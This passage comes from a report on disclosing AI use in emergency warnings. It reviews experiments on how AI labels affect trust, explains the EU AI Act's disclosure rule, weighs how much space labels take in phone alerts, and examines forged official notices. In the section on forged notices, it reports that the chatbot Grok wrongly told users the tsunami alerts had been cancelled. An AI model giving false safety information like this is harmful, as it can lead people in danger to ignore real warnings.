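| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | News headlines | Accuracy and willingness to share | −2.7% |
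| Wang and colleagues | A news article on a basic income | Accuracy | −4.1% |
| Lim and Schmälzle | AI-written messages against vaping | Effectiveness | −2.0%, not significant |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Arguments for four policies | Support for the policy | +0.1%, not significant |

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample, because it drew 3,861 British adults at random from a list of addresses instead of taking volunteers. The AI label lowered people's rating of the article's accuracy and their interest in the policy it covered, but not their support for that policy. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023) asked 142 young adults to rate messages by a language model and tweets by people. Without labels, the model's messages scored 0.13 points higher on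 a five-point scale. With accurate labels on both, the difference fell to 0.02 points.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest exception. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an argument that GPT-4o had written for a little-known policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The arguments raised support by almost 10 points out of 100 whatever the label, and the label did not significantly change how accurate people thought the argument was.

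The label's wording may explain part of this, since "expert AI model" is more flattering than "generated by AI". The type of message probably matters more. Readers can weigh an argument about college athletes, but they can't check whether a dam is leaking and have to take the sender's word for it. The findings of Gallegos and colleagues are therefore less reassuring about alerts than about leaflets that give reasons. In the same study, older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. That result came from a comparison of many subgroups, so it may be due to chance, but it is worth testing with warnings because older people are often at greater risk in a disaster.

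Labels seem to affect what people think of a text more than what they decide to do about it. The British readers rated the article lower, but their support for the policy did not fall with it. A review called *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which people thought an adviser was less competent after learning it was an AI, but thought the advice was just as good and were as willing to use it. But the review also covers an experiment in which an AI label made arguments significantly less persuasive.

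Some older evidence covers subjects closer to warnings. Before ChatGPT, newsrooms already used simple software to write weather forecasts and earthquake reports. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* explains that studies disagreed on whether readers found such short news reports less credible, and that a meta-analysis found only small differences.

Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* reports the most favourable result for disclosure. In a survey of communication professionals and the public in the United States and Britain, trust increased when a crisis message made the use of AI clear, especially if it also mentioned human oversight. This fits Altay and Gilardi's finding that an explanation removes the penalty, and suggests that disclosure can also increase trust. Cheng's account gives no sample size and no figure for the increase, so it is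 hard to compare with a fall of 3%. The result may also depend on the comparison people make. Those who have just said that they value openness may reward an organisation for it, while those who see only a labelled post have no unlabelled version to compare it with and so no reason to reward the disclosure.

Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes newsrooms that tried fuller disclosures, telling real readers how and why they had used AI and what human oversight they kept. As the title suggests, the disclosures both helped and hurt trust. An agency that adds "checked by staff" to its label may lose less trust, but it shouldn't expect to gain any.

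### Labels on true and false posts

In an experiment in China, labelling posts as AI-generated made true ones less credible to readers and false ones more credible. Supporters of labels often hope they will do the opposite by making people read more critically. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes the work, which Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang published in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2026. They showed 433 people eight posts about food safety and disease, in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, half from accurate information and half from rumours that an official Chinese website had debunked. Each post appeared with or without a red warning that AI had generated it.

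The AI label lowered belief in the true posts by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale and raised belief in the false ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of AI as objective but cold. The label may therefore make a false claim presented as fact seem more objective, while making a good explanation seem to lack the human expertise that readers expect. This is an interpretation, since the experiment didn't measure how objective people thought AI was as they read.

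Lin and Zhang's result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike. Lin and Zhang note that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West, which may explain some of the difference. They also chose false posts that most people in a small trial had already found hard to believe, so belief had more room to rise than to fall. They removed the names and pictures of the accounts, whereas a real warning includes the name of the sheriff or the health department.

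Neither experiment provides evidence that a label helps people tell good advice from bad. If a county labels its accurate page on boiling water during an outbreak, a few readers may not believe it, and the same label on a rumour about garlic would not reliably deter people from following it.

### When AI is the source of the warning

These experiments all concerned who had written a text, but people may also get a warning that appears to come from an AI system, such as a weather app or a chatbot, alongside one from the government. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments on this with 599 residents of China. People trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When the two agreed, trust rose further, and so did people's intention to protect themselves. When they conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly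 because they expected to regret ignoring it.

The first result is one reason not to name AI as the sender of an alert. Residents who see "Mill County Sheriff" know who is answerable for the warning. "Mill County AI Alert System" would replace a trusted source with a less trusted one, even if the same officials had approved the same words. Companies seem to face a similar problem. *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people found crisis statements credited to AI less credible than those credited to a person.

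The second result matters because some people now ask a chatbot to confirm a warning, and they may leave sooner if it does. The county can make confirmation more likely by posting the full warning as plain text on a public web page, since a chatbot can find and read text more easily than a picture of a map.

People's tendency to follow the more severe warning is fairly safe, since it leads them to leave when they are unsure. But participants only said what they intended to do in an imagined scenario, and someone who would rather stay at home may prefer to believe the milder warning.

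### What European law requires

European Union law partly settles whether to disclose AI use. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations, including public authorities, to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Flood warnings and vaccine advice plainly concern the public interest.

The duty falls away if two conditions both hold:

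- the text has gone through human review or editorial control
- a person or organisation has editorial responsibility for publishing it.

If a Dutch water authority uses a model to draft a flood warning, an officer checks the draft and the authority publishes it under its own name, the article doesn't require a label. If the authority instead sends out automatic translations that nobody has read, as the US National Weather Service does on its website, it would probably have to label them. Taking responsibility for the text afterwards isn't enough, because the exception also requires human review. A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

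An official can click "approve" without reading the draft, so an agency may need its approval records to show that a review took place.

The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. There was some confusion about the date because the EU was amending the Act. The amending regulation came into force on July 27 and postponed other deadlines, as the law firm COBALT explains, but did not change this one. Most of the rules for high-risk systems, including those that would cover AI for dispatching ambulances, won't apply until December 2027, according to Ropes & Gray. The same article of the Act also requires organisations to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious, so a European fire service with a public chatbot can't rely on the exception for reviewed text.

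Companies that supply the models have a separate duty to mark AI output so that software can detect it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives December 2, 2026, as the deadline for systems that were already on the market in August. Marks in a short text may not survive editing, and a 360-character alert contains little text for a detector to analyze. On a long advice page, though, marks could help outsiders discover that an agency used AI without disclosing it.

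The exception also fits readers' assumption that "AI-generated" means nobody checked the text, since the law requires the label mainly for unchecked text. If agencies labeled only unchecked text, that assumption would be roughly correct. The Act doesn't bind American counties, but they could adopt the same rule.

### What a label costs in characters

A label saying that AI was used takes up very little of a web page, but in a phone alert it uses space that could go to instructions. The character counts below include the full stop and the space before the label.

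| Wording | Characters | Share of 360 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-written." | 12 | 3% | Suggests that nobody checked it |
| "Translated by AI." | 18 | 5% | Leaves open whether anyone checked the translation |
| "This message was edited by AI." | 31 | 9% | Did no better than "generated" with CDC posts |
| "This message was generated by AI." | 34 | 9% | Lowered belief in CDC posts |
| "Drafted with AI, checked by staff." | 35 | 10% | True only if staff did check it |
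| "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." | 66 | 18% | Lowered belief in a news article |
| "AI helped write this alert. The sheriff's office checked and approved it." | 74 | 21% | Takes the place of two instructions |

The corrected alert about Mill Creek Dam is 347 characters long, which leaves 13 of the 360 allowed. Of the seven labels, only "AI-written." fits, and it is the most misleading because it leaves out the engineers, the sheriff and the reviewer. To fit "Drafted with AI, checked by staff", the official would have to cut "Take medicines and pets." To fit the longest label, the official would also have to cut the sentence about Main Street being closed at the bridge. In the 90-character version, the 35-character label would take up more than a third of the message.

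To escape the flood, people in the town don't need to know that AI helped draft the warning. A label might also lead people to delay leaving while they try to find out whether a computer made the decision. None of the experiments tested a label on an urgent alert from a named local agency, so this delay is only a prediction. Even so, removing a road closure from the warning to make room for a label would be a poor choice.

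The county can disclose its use of AI where it has room, on a permanent page that residents can read before any emergency and on the longer pages that AI helped to write. A notice on an outbreak page could read:

> We used AI to help draft this page from the health department's advice. A county doctor checked every instruction on June 3. If you find a mistake, call [number].

This notice says what the AI did, who checked the result and when, and what a reader can do about an error. It resembles the medium definition that removed the penalty for headlines, though nobody has tested this wording. The county should publish it only if the doctor has checked every instruction. If the doctor only skimmed the page and a reporter finds out, people will learn that the county told them something false about the check that was meant to reassure them.

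Unchecked translations need a different notice, because readers can use the information. A notice such as "Computer translation. No one has checked it." gives a Vietnamese speaker a reason to compare the times and street names with the English, or to ask a neighbour who reads both languages. The notice has to be in Vietnamese, and a person should translate it once, in advance. It may make some people hesitate, but the translation could in fact contain errors.

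### Forged official notices

Disclosure labels also have to work when fake messages are circulating. On July 29, 2025, phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts after an earthquake off Russia. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, describes how AI-generated videos of giant waves then spread on social media, many with millions of views. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled. Other fakes have imitated governments. In 2023, hackers broadcast a fake announcement of martial law by Vladimir Putin in Russian border regions. A fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky urging Ukrainians to surrender also appeared after hackers breached a Ukrainian news site.

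An AI label can't expose forgeries like these, because a forger can leave it off or copy it along with the county's logo. It could also make a genuine warning look suspect if people have learned from the fakes that "AI" means "not real". Beaty describes a related danger that legal scholars call the liar's dividend, in which people who know that convincing fakes exist dismiss real evidence more easily or hesitate over a real warning.

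Altay and Gilardi tested whether labelling some headlines made people trust unlabelled ones more, and found no significant effect in either experiment. That is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that labelling some official messages would make people trust unlabelled forgeries more, although a headline without a source is not much like a forged evacuation order with the sheriff's name on it.

Denying the use of AI is no better as a defence. Anyone can forge the statement "No AI was used in this message", and in the CDC experiment it brought the agency no significant benefit over saying nothing about AI. The statement is also a promise that a single employee could break by using a chatbot.

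People need a way to check that a notice came from the agency, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Beaty recommends that agencies sign their content digitally and keep their branding consistent. A resident looking at a screenshot in a group chat can't see the signatures that IPAWS requires. Cameras and editing software can attach a signed record to an image showing when someone took or changed it and whether AI made it, though Beaty notes that few social networks display these records. The badges in the CDC experiment used the design of one such scheme, so displaying AI use this way may reduce belief slightly, as it did in the experiment.

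A county can take simpler steps this year. It can use one web address for every emergency and print it on the leaflets residents keep by the door, so that anyone who gets a forwarded screenshot knows where to check it. It can also promise never to publish AI-made pictures of real events. This is easier to keep than a promise about text, and it gives people a reason to doubt a dramatic video with the county's seal on it. Beaty also advises authorities to announce the end of a danger as deliberately as its start. If the county always ends an evacuation with a second phone alert, a family in a shelter has good reason to stay there when a chatbot says the warning has been cancelled but no alert has arrived.
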